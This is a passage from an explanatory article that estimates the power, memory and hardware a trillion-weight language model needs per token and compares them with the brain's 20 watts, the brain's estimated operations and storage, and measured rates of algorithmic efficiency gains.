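# How much power and hardware AI would need after better algorithms and in-memory computing

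## What does it take to run a large AI model today, and where does the energy go?

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network. It does a long chain of simple arithmetic using billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Running one of the largest models takes several specialised processors and several kilowatts of electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and fills about 1.3 litres. These figures let us compare the hardware's power use and size with the brain's, but it is much harder to say how much computing the brain does with its 20 watts.

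The model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The writing stage is called decoding, and using a finished model to answer prompts is called inference. Before that, developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its weights until its predictions improve. The weights then stay fixed. Training happens once per model, while inference happens again for every answer. Google reported processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier, according to Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*. They also cite an estimate that, for one family of open models, a few hundred million requests use as much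 energy as training did.

Energy is measured in joules and power in watts. One watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. For a single calculation, a convenient unit is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule.

Nearly all of a model's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), which multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a running sum. A MAC conventionally counts as two operations. A plain ("dense") model uses every weight once for each new token, so a model with a trillion weights performs a trillion MACs, or two trillion operations, per token, plus some more for looking back over the earlier text. Chip makers quote efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. Because a watt is one joule per second, this equals trillions of operations per joule. A chip at 1 TOPS/W therefore uses 1 picojoule (pJ) per operation, and a chip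 at 10 TOPS/W uses 0.1 pJ.

### Two sums

Two sums are enough for most estimates of what a model needs:

Power = tokens per second × (operations × energy per operation + bytes moved × energy per byte) + overhead

Volume = stored bytes ÷ storage density + cooling and supply

The operations and bytes in the power sum are the ones needed for one token. The overhead is the power the machine draws just to stay on and ready.

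The power sum looks like bookkeeping, but measurements support its form. Niu and colleagues ran three models of 7 to 14 billion weights on two kinds of NVIDIA processor, the GH200 and the newer GB300, and varied both the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. They then fitted a formula to the energy of each token. For one 7-billion-weight model on the GB300 it comes out as

joules per token ≈ 0.01 + 0.117 × (GB of weights) + 0.19 × (GB of cache) + 199 × (seconds per token)

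The cache here is the key-value cache, the model's working memory of the text so far. It grows with every token, and the model rereads it to write the next one. Both gigabyte figures are per token written, so when several requests share one reading of the weights, each token's figure includes only its share of the data read.

With its coefficients fixed, the formula predicted average energies in new conditions to within 3.73%. Dropping either the bytes or the time from the formula raised the worst errors on the GB300 above 10%. However, the coefficients were estimated statistically, without metering the parts separately, and they cover only the processor boards, excluding the host computer and cooling. The fitted values are about 120 pJ for each byte of weights a GB300 reads and uses, plus about 200 W per board for as long as the job lasts.

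### A model with a trillion weights

This section's example is a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same case for comparison in *Physical Foundation Models*, with processors similar to NVIDIA's B200. Each card has 192 GB of memory and can read it at 8 TB per second. They estimate the card's volume at about 1,000 cubic centimetres, excluding the chassis and cooling.

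The weights take up 1,000 GB. Five cards hold only 960 GB, so the model needs six. Six cards have a volume of 6 litres, equal to between four and five human brains, not counting a case, fan or power supply.

Reading all of a card's memory once takes 192 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 24 milliseconds, which Wright and colleagues round to 25. The cards read in parallel, so the whole machine also needs roughly 25 ms to generate one token, if the cards lose no time exchanging data. One user then gets about 40 tokens a second, far faster than people read.

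For the power, the published limits give a range. The H200, which preceded the B200, has a budget of 700 W. Niu and colleagues ran the later GB300 at a limit of 1,300 W. Six cards therefore draw between 4.2 and 7.8 kW when fully loaded. The power sum gives a figure inside that range. Use the fitted 120 pJ per byte and 200 W per board, and add 1 pJ for each MAC:

40 × (10¹² × 1 pJ + 10¹² × 120 pJ) + 6 × 200 W = 40 × (1 J + 120 J) + 1,200 W ≈ 6,000 W

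So the machine draws about 6 kW, as much as 300 brains, and spends about 150 J on each token. The agreement supports these figures only to the first digit, because the calculation applies a formula from models of at most 14 billion weights, stored at 16 bits, to a model about seventy times as large. It also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for each token. Many of the largest current models use only a small share of theirs, which changes the result considerably.

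Wright and colleagues assume 1 pJ per 8-bit operation but count only one operation per weight, so their 1 pJ covers a whole multiply-accumulate (MAC). On the usual count of two operations per MAC, that is 2 TOPS/W. The difference hardly matters here because arithmetic accounts for only 1 J out of 150. A chip whose arithmetic used no energy would still draw almost 6 kW.

### The memory bottleneck

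Most of the other 149 J goes to moving weights. A processor like the B200 does its arithmetic on one set of chips and stores the weights on another, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Every weight has to move from the memory to the processor for each token. The processor doesn't have room to store a trillion weights, so it fetches them all again for the next token.

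The wiring sets a rough minimum on the energy needed to move data between memory and processor. Sending one bit along a nanometre of chip wiring takes about 10⁻¹⁹ J, so sending a byte (eight bits) one centimetre takes about 8 pJ. Real memory uses several times more. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on three H200 systems, using a program that does little but read memory. The memory drew 248 W, about 35% of the processor's total power budget, while delivering 4.52 TB per second, which works out to 55 pJ per byte.

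Other figures are about half of that. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a new inference processor, cites a reported 3.44 pJ per bit, or about 28 pJ per byte, for the same generation of memory. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) estimate roughly 40 W for a stack of the next generation, HBM4, that delivers 1,638 GB per second, which works out to 24 pJ per byte. The measured figure is a better guide to a working machine because it comes from real chips under heavy load and includes the power that the memory draws just to stay ready. The 120 pJ that Niu and colleagues fitted is higher still, plausibly because it also includes the energy to move each byte through the processor's caches and wiring after it leaves the memory.

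The arithmetic takes much less energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, laid out a circuit for 8-bit MACs in a modern (5-nanometre-class) manufacturing process, simulated every switching gate, and got 0.246 pJ per MAC. The small constant in Niu and colleagues' fits suggests somewhat more, about 1.2 to 1.8 pJ per 16-bit MAC if all of it is arithmetic. One picojoule is therefore a fair round number for an 8-bit MAC. Fetching a weight takes at least 55 times as much energy as using it once, on the measured figure, and over 200 times as much if the simulated circuit is the better guide.

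The same separation limits speed. A graphics processor can do up to about a thousand low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, but generating a token for a single user takes only two operations per weight, so most of the arithmetic units sit idle. Ma and Patterson report that this imbalance grew from 2012 to 2022, as the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They argue that the industry runs language models on chips designed for training, which is limited by arithmetic, while decoding needs better memory and faster links between chips.

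Newer processors will not necessarily use much less energy to read memory. Rubin, the successor to the B200 generation, has eight stacks of HBM4. At the maximum speed per stack that Ma and Patterson list, these would deliver about 16 TB per second, twice the B200's rate, and cut the 25 ms roughly in half. But Olgun and colleagues project, using a model they checked against the H200, that HBM4 at full speed will use between 0 and 6% less energy per bit than its predecessor. Generating tokens twice as fast would therefore take nearly twice the memory power.

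One remedy is to keep everything in the small, fast memory on the processor chip. Groq and Cerebras both tried this, but Ma and Patterson point out that language models soon outgrew the space and both companies had to add external memory. Ma and Patterson suggest, among other things, stacks of flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, which keeps its contents without power. By their rough estimates, each stack would hold 512 GB and read 1,638 GB per second for under 80 W. Two stacks would hold the trillion-weight model in place of six cards' worth of HBM. The machine would be smaller, but reading the whole model would take 0.3 seconds, and the energy per byte could be as high as 49 pJ, much like HBM now. Denser memory does not save much power if the weights still have to travel to the processor. Ma and Patterson also propose putting the arithmetic closer to the memory, for instance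 on the bottom chip of each HBM stack, where they expect it to use two to three times less power. In-memory computing goes further and does the arithmetic where the weights are stored.

For small models, reading the weights from memory takes only part of the time needed to produce a token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed seven open models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on NVIDIA's B300, each serving one user. Each token took about 1.1 ms regardless of model size, plus about 0.17 ms for each gigabyte of weights, which is close to what the memory speed predicts. They attribute most of the fixed time to layers of software and to the many small steps that a general-purpose chip has to schedule. For models under 2 billion weights, this overhead is most of the time per token. It would be a small part of the trillion-weight model's 25 ms per token, though a larger model has more steps to schedule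 and six cards to coordinate.

### Sharing the machine

Operators avoid much of the energy used to fetch weights by batching, or processing many users' requests together. The processor fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch before discarding it, so a hundred users can share one fetch. They can't share the arithmetic, because each user needs a separate MAC for every weight, or the key-value cache, because each conversation is different.

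The baseline machine's six cards hold 1,152 GB, which leaves about 150 GB after the weights. Suppose 100 users share that, with 1.5 GB of cache each. (Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, fills 1.5 GB in about 13,000 tokens, so this is a modest allowance.) Each step now writes 100 tokens. It uses 120 J for the weights, 29 J for the caches and 100 J for the arithmetic, which is now a large share of the total. The GB300's limit of 1,300 W per card lengthens the step to about 38 ms.

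| | One user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the six cards | 6 kW | 7.8 kW |
| Power per user | 6,000 W | 78 W |
| Tokens per second for each user | 40 | 27 |
| Energy per token | 150 J | 3 J |

If each multiply-accumulate operation uses 0.25 pJ rather than 1 pJ, the shared machine generates 38 tokens a second for each user at about 2 J per token. The power per user stays at 78 W because the cards run at their power limit in both cases.

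The machine's power draw can fairly be compared to that of 300 brains or of four, depending on whether one person uses the whole machine or many share it. The shared figure, 78 W per person, is the right one for estimating the power needed to give each person access to a large model. It can go lower, since few people need 27 tokens a second. If the same 100 users each receive three tokens a second, about the pace of speech, the power sum gives roughly 1.9 kW, or 19 W per person, most of it overhead. This estimate depends heavily on the fitted 200 W per board, which nobody has tested at so slow a pace. A model inside a robot, or on a desk with no connection to a data centre, has only one user, so the whole machine's power counts. The same is true of a brain, because other people cannot use its synapses between thoughts.

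Measured gains from batching vary widely, and the length of the text explains much of the spread. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on one H100, an older NVIDIA processor, going from one request to 64 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47, not far from the ideal 64. On the B300, with about 16,000 tokens of text per user, Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that going from one user to sixteen cut it by a factor of less than three. Each user needs a separate 1.9 GB cache, so sixteen caches take up far more memory than the 2 GB of shared weights in their small model. Batching also made each user wait 6.35 ms for a token instead of 2.15 ms. Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that a fair score multiplies energy by delay, and on that score batching made almost no difference on the B300.

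Longer prompts also reduce the energy saved by batching. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by whole requests, including reading the prompt. With answers of only ten tokens, a batch of sixteen used 6.31 times less energy per token than single requests when the prompt was 512 tokens long, but only 1.17 times less when it was about 4,000. Reading a prompt already uses each weight many times, so batching has little waste left to remove.

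### Measured energy per token and per query

Published figures for energy use per token differ by a factor of twenty or more, even among small models, mostly because the measurements cover different things.

| Source | Processor and model | Conditions | Joules per token | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manohararajah and Thangarasa | B300, 1.7 billion weights | 1 user, 16,000 tokens of text | 0.99 | Board, writing only |
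| Manohararajah and Thangarasa | B300, 1.7 billion weights | 16 users, same length | 0.35 | Board, writing only |
| Niu and colleagues | GH200, 7 billion weights | 12 requests, 6,144 tokens of text | 0.32 | Board, writing only |
| Niu and colleagues | GH200, 7 billion weights | 12 requests, 14,336 tokens of text | 0.64 | Board, writing only |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues | H200, 1 billion weights | 16 requests, 4,000-token prompt, 10-token answer | 7.46 | Processor, prompt and answer |
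| Vellaisamy and colleagues | H200, 1 billion weights | Same, 512-token answer | 0.72 | Processor, prompt and answer |

The smallest model uses the most energy per token, 7.46 J, because the energy needed to read a 4,000-token prompt is divided among only ten answer tokens. With a 512-token answer, the energy per token falls tenfold, but the energy for the whole request rises fivefold, from about 74 J to 370 J, or 0.1 watt-hours. For a person asking a question, energy per request is the more informative measure.

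Software can matter as much as hardware. Longer caches explain only part of the doubling in the GH200 rows. Niu and colleagues attribute much of it to a setting in the serving program, which appears to switch to a slower mode once the text passes 8,192 tokens. The B300 figures also warrant some caution because Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a competing chip but has not yet made one. They ran the standard serving software as shipped and estimate that careful tuning would halve the B300's disadvantage.

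None of these measurements includes the host computer, the network or the cooling. Companies sometimes publish per-query figures that include them. Google's production accounting, as Niu and colleagues describe it, includes the host machines, the spare capacity that Google keeps running for busy periods, and the data centre's overhead, so its results should be higher than any board measurement of the same work.

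Direct measurements of trillion-weight models are much scarcer, so estimates have to fill the gaps. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.374 J per written token for a model of 120 billion weights, using a formula that scales with the number of weights. A trillion weights would then need 3.1 J, close to the 2 to 3 J of the shared baseline machine. The formula includes the energy for arithmetic but not for fetching the weights, so it only applies to a machine with many users. On the baseline's figures, a 500-token answer takes about 0.4 watt-hours when 100 users share the cards, which is what a brain uses in a little over a minute. With only one user on the machine, the same answer takes about 21 watt-hours, or what a brain uses in about an hour.

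A single user can already stay under 20 W with a small enough model. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) reports running language models on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, whose main chip drew 8.5 to 11.7 W. One of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, has about a billion weights, a thousandth as many as the baseline. The model that drew the least power, 8.5 W, used about twice as much energy per token as Llama because it has 6.9 billion weights to fetch from and took longer to process each token.

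## How much computing and memory does the brain get from 20 watts?

The brain's 20 watts is a measurement, but its operations per second are an estimate that depends on what counts as an operation. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and occasionally fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells. An arriving spike can make the synapse release a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. One could count the spikes, their arrivals at synapses or the movements of molecules. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain on a computer would take 10¹⁵ operations per second with a model that treats neurons in groups, and 10⁴³ with one that simulates single molecules.

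Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collects these and many other figures to answer a narrower question: how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software? He compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying the only existing one, which can show that a certain number is enough but not how few a better builder would need. He consulted more than 30 experts and warns that the science is far from settled.

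### Counting events at synapses

Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the number of spikes that reach each one per second and by the number of operations it takes to imitate the effect of one spike.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. The firing rate is harder to pin down. Many older estimates used 10 or even 100 spikes per second, but recordings tend to pick out the busiest cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can afford an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate what a spike costs. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, which gives

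(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second

The simplest model of an event takes one operation. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply, and the computer only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. A fuller model also includes how the spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith uses as a guide, allows 40 operations for that and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith takes 100 as his high figure, to allow for things he might be missing. The total is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

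He separately estimates the computation needed to determine when neurons fire. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron every millisecond, whether or not it has received a signal. A simple model by Izhikevich takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ per second for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 10¹⁷. Both totals fall within his existing range. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as the chemicals that drift between cells, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

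The weakest assumption in this estimate is that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. If a faithful model had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, even with one operation per update.

Carlsmith checks the result in three other ways. The functional method starts from a part of the nervous system that engineers can imitate. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling that up by weight, energy, neurons or synapses gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight because they vary so widely and the retina is so unlike the rest of the brain. The limit method divides 20 watts by the least energy that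 physics allows for erasing a bit, which caps the brain at roughly 10²² bit erasures per second. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers pass messages through a network, then assumes that both have the same ratio of arithmetic to messages. It gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith did not vet it.

Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

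### The case for about 10¹⁴

Two essays argue for a figure near the lower end. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's method and lowers each factor. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher count seems to rest on an unexplained number in a talk and on rounding up several quantities at once. Cortical neurons have thousands of synapses each, but many other neurons have fewer. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is more accurate than 1, and that one operation per event is plenty. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

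Byrnes then argues that even this estimate is too high, because it counts the operations needed to imitate neurons, and achieving the same results directly should take fewer. A laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them itself. Carlsmith makes the same point with NVIDIA's V100 chip. It performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, but someone who didn't understand it might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹, which is 200,000 times too high. Byrnes would cut the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 on these grounds, though he says he offers no justification for that number. He keeps 10¹⁴ operations per second as a "very conservative upper bound" on what human-level AI would need.

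In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell reaches about the same estimate without assuming that the brain is wasteful. He estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁴ low-precision analog multiply-adds per second. Spikes are all-or-nothing, but their timing can carry graded values, and synapses have short-term mechanisms that can decode them, so he counts each synaptic event as a multiplication or a few operations. He argues that precision is low because analog signals are carried by charged particles, and random variation in their number adds noise. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles, so an 8-bit multiplication needs on the order of 100,000. That is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal. Most synapses are small and probably work at well below 8 bits.

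Cannell's count is 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second if each multiply-add counts as two operations. This is a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure, which is close agreement for this subject.

These operations are sparse, though, and a graphics processor reaches its advertised speed only on dense ones, where it multiplies every number in a table, including the zeros. One reader makes this objection in the discussion below Byrnes's essay. A dense version of the brain's network would have at least ten times as many connections, most of them zero, and would have to process them all about 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁷ operations per second instead of 10¹⁴. Anyone running the brain's network on today's processors would need the extra thousandfold, even though it comes from the chip's design rather than the brain's.

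### Why detailed models give much higher figures

The highest estimates come from people who think a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. Signals reach most neurons through dendrites, branching fibres that can produce spikes of their own. One study of living animals found that dendrites fire five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Extra steps in the dendrites need not add much computation. Carlsmith considers a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one threshold-like step that takes 10 operations requires 1,010 operations in total. If the dendrites instead form ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own step before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branches than inputs, so in this kind of model the number of operations can grow at most about elevenfold. The dendrites' steps make up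 a larger share of the computation if a computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond while spikes are rare.

In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. When they removed its effects from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-accumulates for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. For a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 2 × 10²¹ operations per second.

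This figure is better read as the computation needed to simulate the brain than as the computation the brain performs. The network had to match the cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. The brain's tasks may not require that precision, so a smaller network might do as well. The multiplication also treats every neuron as a large cortical one, but about half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which have comparatively few synapses. Carlsmith adds that a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt that it performs this much computation. At 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, 20 watts would provide only 10⁻²⁰ J per operation. That is a few times the minimum for erasing one bit, and an ordinary multiplication involves many bits.

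Stiefel and Coggan published a still higher estimate in 2023. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Their benchmark was the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain with biologically realistic circuits. Such a simulation models much more of a cell's biology than its signalling, and it runs on ordinary computers, so the estimate includes the inefficiency of using one kind of machine to imitate another. The figure would be right if thinking depended on all that detail. Nobody has shown that it does, but neuroscientists can't yet rule it out because they don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform.

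### How much the brain can store and how much it knows

Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more than estimates of its speed, partly because some measure capacity and others measure useful content. Capacity is the number of bits the synapses could hold. Useful content is the fewest bits needed to record what a person has learned. For example, a large neural network trained on a single word has almost no useful content despite its enormous capacity.

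For capacity, the usual starting point is the number of different strengths that a synapse can have. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates that Carlsmith lists go down to 1 bit or less. Cannell uses 5 bits:

10¹⁴ synapses × 5 bits = 5 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 60 terabytes (TB)

He notes that a nearly complete recording of everything a person senses over a lifetime would need about as much storage, and doubts that this is a coincidence. Sixty terabytes in the brain's 1.3 litres is about 46 TB per litre, compared with about 0.2 TB per litre for the six cards that hold the trillion-weight model.

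Byrnes instead estimates how much information the brain contains, and his first estimate was 10 gigabytes (GB) or less. He reasons that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kinds of things a language model also knows, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about the world. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, would compress to about 100 GB and still contain 100 times as much of this material as any person. That would put about 1 GB in a tenth of the cortex, and about 10 GB in the whole cortex. As a check, permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would add up to 10 GB, which struck him as rather a lot.

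He later raised the limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of memory savants. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed well, that text would take up only about 3 GB. But Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows how much visual detail he remembered along with the words.

Even 100 GB is less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests some reasons why the brain might need so many synapses to store so little. A synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a computer program would store the rule once. Learning may also need spare capacity to keep track of many possible explanations until the evidence favours one.

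Readers raised two good objections in the discussion below his essay. One says that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that a language model of that period already stored everything human-level language requires. Another argues that the brain's bulk makes it efficient, because a large, sparse store can activate only the part it needs to answer a question, while a compact one has to use most of its contents. On that view, compressing the brain's knowledge into 100 GB would save memory but take more computation and energy.

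Hardware that copied the brain's wiring synapse by synapse would need the full 60 TB of memory, but software that only had to store what a person knows might fit into 100 GB, a tenth of the trillion-weight model's size.

### Where the 20 watts go

A neuron uses energy even when it is silent. It keeps a voltage of about 60 to 70 millivolts across its membrane by constantly pumping charged atoms in and out, and each spike lets some of them leak back, so the pumps have to work harder afterwards. According to Lennie's 2003 figures, as Carlsmith reports them, the cortex spends its energy roughly like this:

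| Use | Share of the cortex's energy |
|---|---|
| Holding neurons at their resting voltage | 28% |
| Firing spikes | 13% |
| Pumping ions back after spikes | 13% |
| Holding glia, the brain's support cells, at their resting voltage | 10% |
| Everything else, including learning | 36% |

Spikes use about a quarter of the energy, and keeping cells ready uses about two fifths. The second share resembles a processor board's overhead. Neurons use far more energy than glia do. Attwell and Laughlin predicted this in 2001 for signalling in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the synapses. Zhu and colleagues later estimated that neurons use 96% of all the energy consumed there. According to Chiel and colleagues, synapses are among the largest users of energy within neurons, and strengthening, weakening and rebuilding them takes energy too. A processor that only runs a finished model doesn't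 need energy for such changes.

Dividing the brain's 20 W by 10¹⁴ events per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, gives 0.2 pJ per event, including all upkeep. Byrnes quotes a separate estimate of the energy in a typical cortical spike, which converts to 40 to 400 pJ. With 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain, each spike reaches about 1,000 of them, so it uses 0.04 to 0.4 pJ per synapse, which roughly agrees with the first figure.

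If the brain handles 10¹⁴ events per second on 20 watts, it uses about 0.2 pJ for each. A modern chip can already do one arithmetic operation with about that much energy, based on Manohararajah and Thangarasa's figure of 0.246 pJ. But when the trillion-weight machine serves one user, it performs 4 × 10¹³ operations per second and uses about 150 pJ for each, mostly to fetch weights. If the estimate for the brain is right, the machine does less than half as many basic steps per second with 300 times the power.

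The brain avoids fetching weights from memory because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so only spikes have to travel. A neuron may have 10,000 synapses but sends out one signal, so Cannell estimates that the brain moves about 10,000 times less data over long distances than a machine that carries every weight to a processor. He estimates that reading 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic weights once, from memory chips three centimetres away, would take 3,000 J, so reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kW.

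Slow, sparse firing saves most of the rest. In the parts of the brain that handle learning, memory and decisions, neurons are silent most of the time, and a synapse that receives no spike uses little energy beyond its upkeep. Spikes use energy in proportion to the firing rate. By Lennie's figures, neurons averaging 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the entire body does. According to Chiel and colleagues, neurons can fire much faster, but low rates save energy, and the brain may fit more information into each spike by grouping spikes into short bursts or firing several neurons at once.

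The brain's low speed also lets it run such a large memory on so little power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while processors run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell calculates that a machine with as many synapses as the brain would draw about 10 W at the brain's speed, 10 kW if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 MW at the speed of a processor. For a given amount of power, a designer therefore has to trade memory size against speed. The brain has a huge memory that it uses slowly, while a graphics processor is closer to a small memory used quickly.

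### Low, middle and high cases

The table below turns these estimates into three cases. The operations per second come from Carlsmith's method, with his central figure of 10¹⁵ in the middle column. The energy per operation is 20 W divided by each column's operations per second, so a higher count makes the brain look more efficient even though its power is the same. The memory rows vary independently of the others, so the brain could fit the middle column for operations and the low column for memory.

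| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **Operations per second** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| **Energy per operation** | 2 × 10⁻¹² J (2 pJ) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J (0.02 pJ) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J (0.0002 pJ) |
| Equivalent chip efficiency | 0.5 TOPS/W | 50 TOPS/W | 5,000 TOPS/W |
| **Memory capacity** | 12 TB (1 bit per synapse) | 60 TB (5 bits) | 600 TB (5 bits) |
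| **Useful content** | 10 GB | 100 GB | No firm estimate |

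## How fast have better algorithms cut the computation AI needs?

Better algorithms, like better hardware, could narrow the gap in power between a large model and a brain, because they reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers express this saving as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ operations to train a model to a certain test score, and a new method reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²³. Its compute-equivalent gain is 4. If a second improvement has a gain of 3 and neither interferes with the other, the two together have a gain of 12.

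"Algorithm" here includes the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts its weights and, in most studies, the choice of training text.

### Training, running and price

Studies of algorithmic progress measure the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, the computation needed to run a model at that level, or the price customers pay to use it. A machine's power use depends on the computation needed to run the model. Most published rates describe training instead, because anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate the computation. Training a dense model takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running it.

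Better algorithms usually cut the computation needed to train a model by more than they cut the computation needed to run it. If a new method needs a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the training text, training takes a hundredth of the computation, but each token the model writes still takes a tenth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a more extreme example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training computation, but it had only 40% fewer weights, so running it still took more than half as much computation. The 3% also leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which had to be trained before DistilBERT could imitate it.

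Developers can trade computation in training against computation at run time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training can cut run-time computation about tenfold. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, make the opposite trade. One estimate equates their benefit to a tenfold increase in training computation, but they need substantially more computation to run.

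### From image recognition to language models

The first well-known measurement came from image recognition. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, measured the computation needed to train a network to match AlexNet, which set a record in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 44 times less training computation, a halving about every 15 months. They also found an 18-fold saving at run time over five years, and suggested that training and running might improve at similar rates. They had only a few data points on a few tasks and did not know whether the trend would hold elsewhere.

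Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had results on the same few collections of text. The measure of ability was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights and training text:

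loss ≈ A ÷ (weights)^α + B ÷ (training tokens)^β

Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying a model's weights and its training text each by a constant factor every year, and they found the factors that best fitted the data. They compared about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the computation needed to train a model to a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year.

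Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some improvements may work only at large scale, and that their trend isn't compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to perform like much larger ones.

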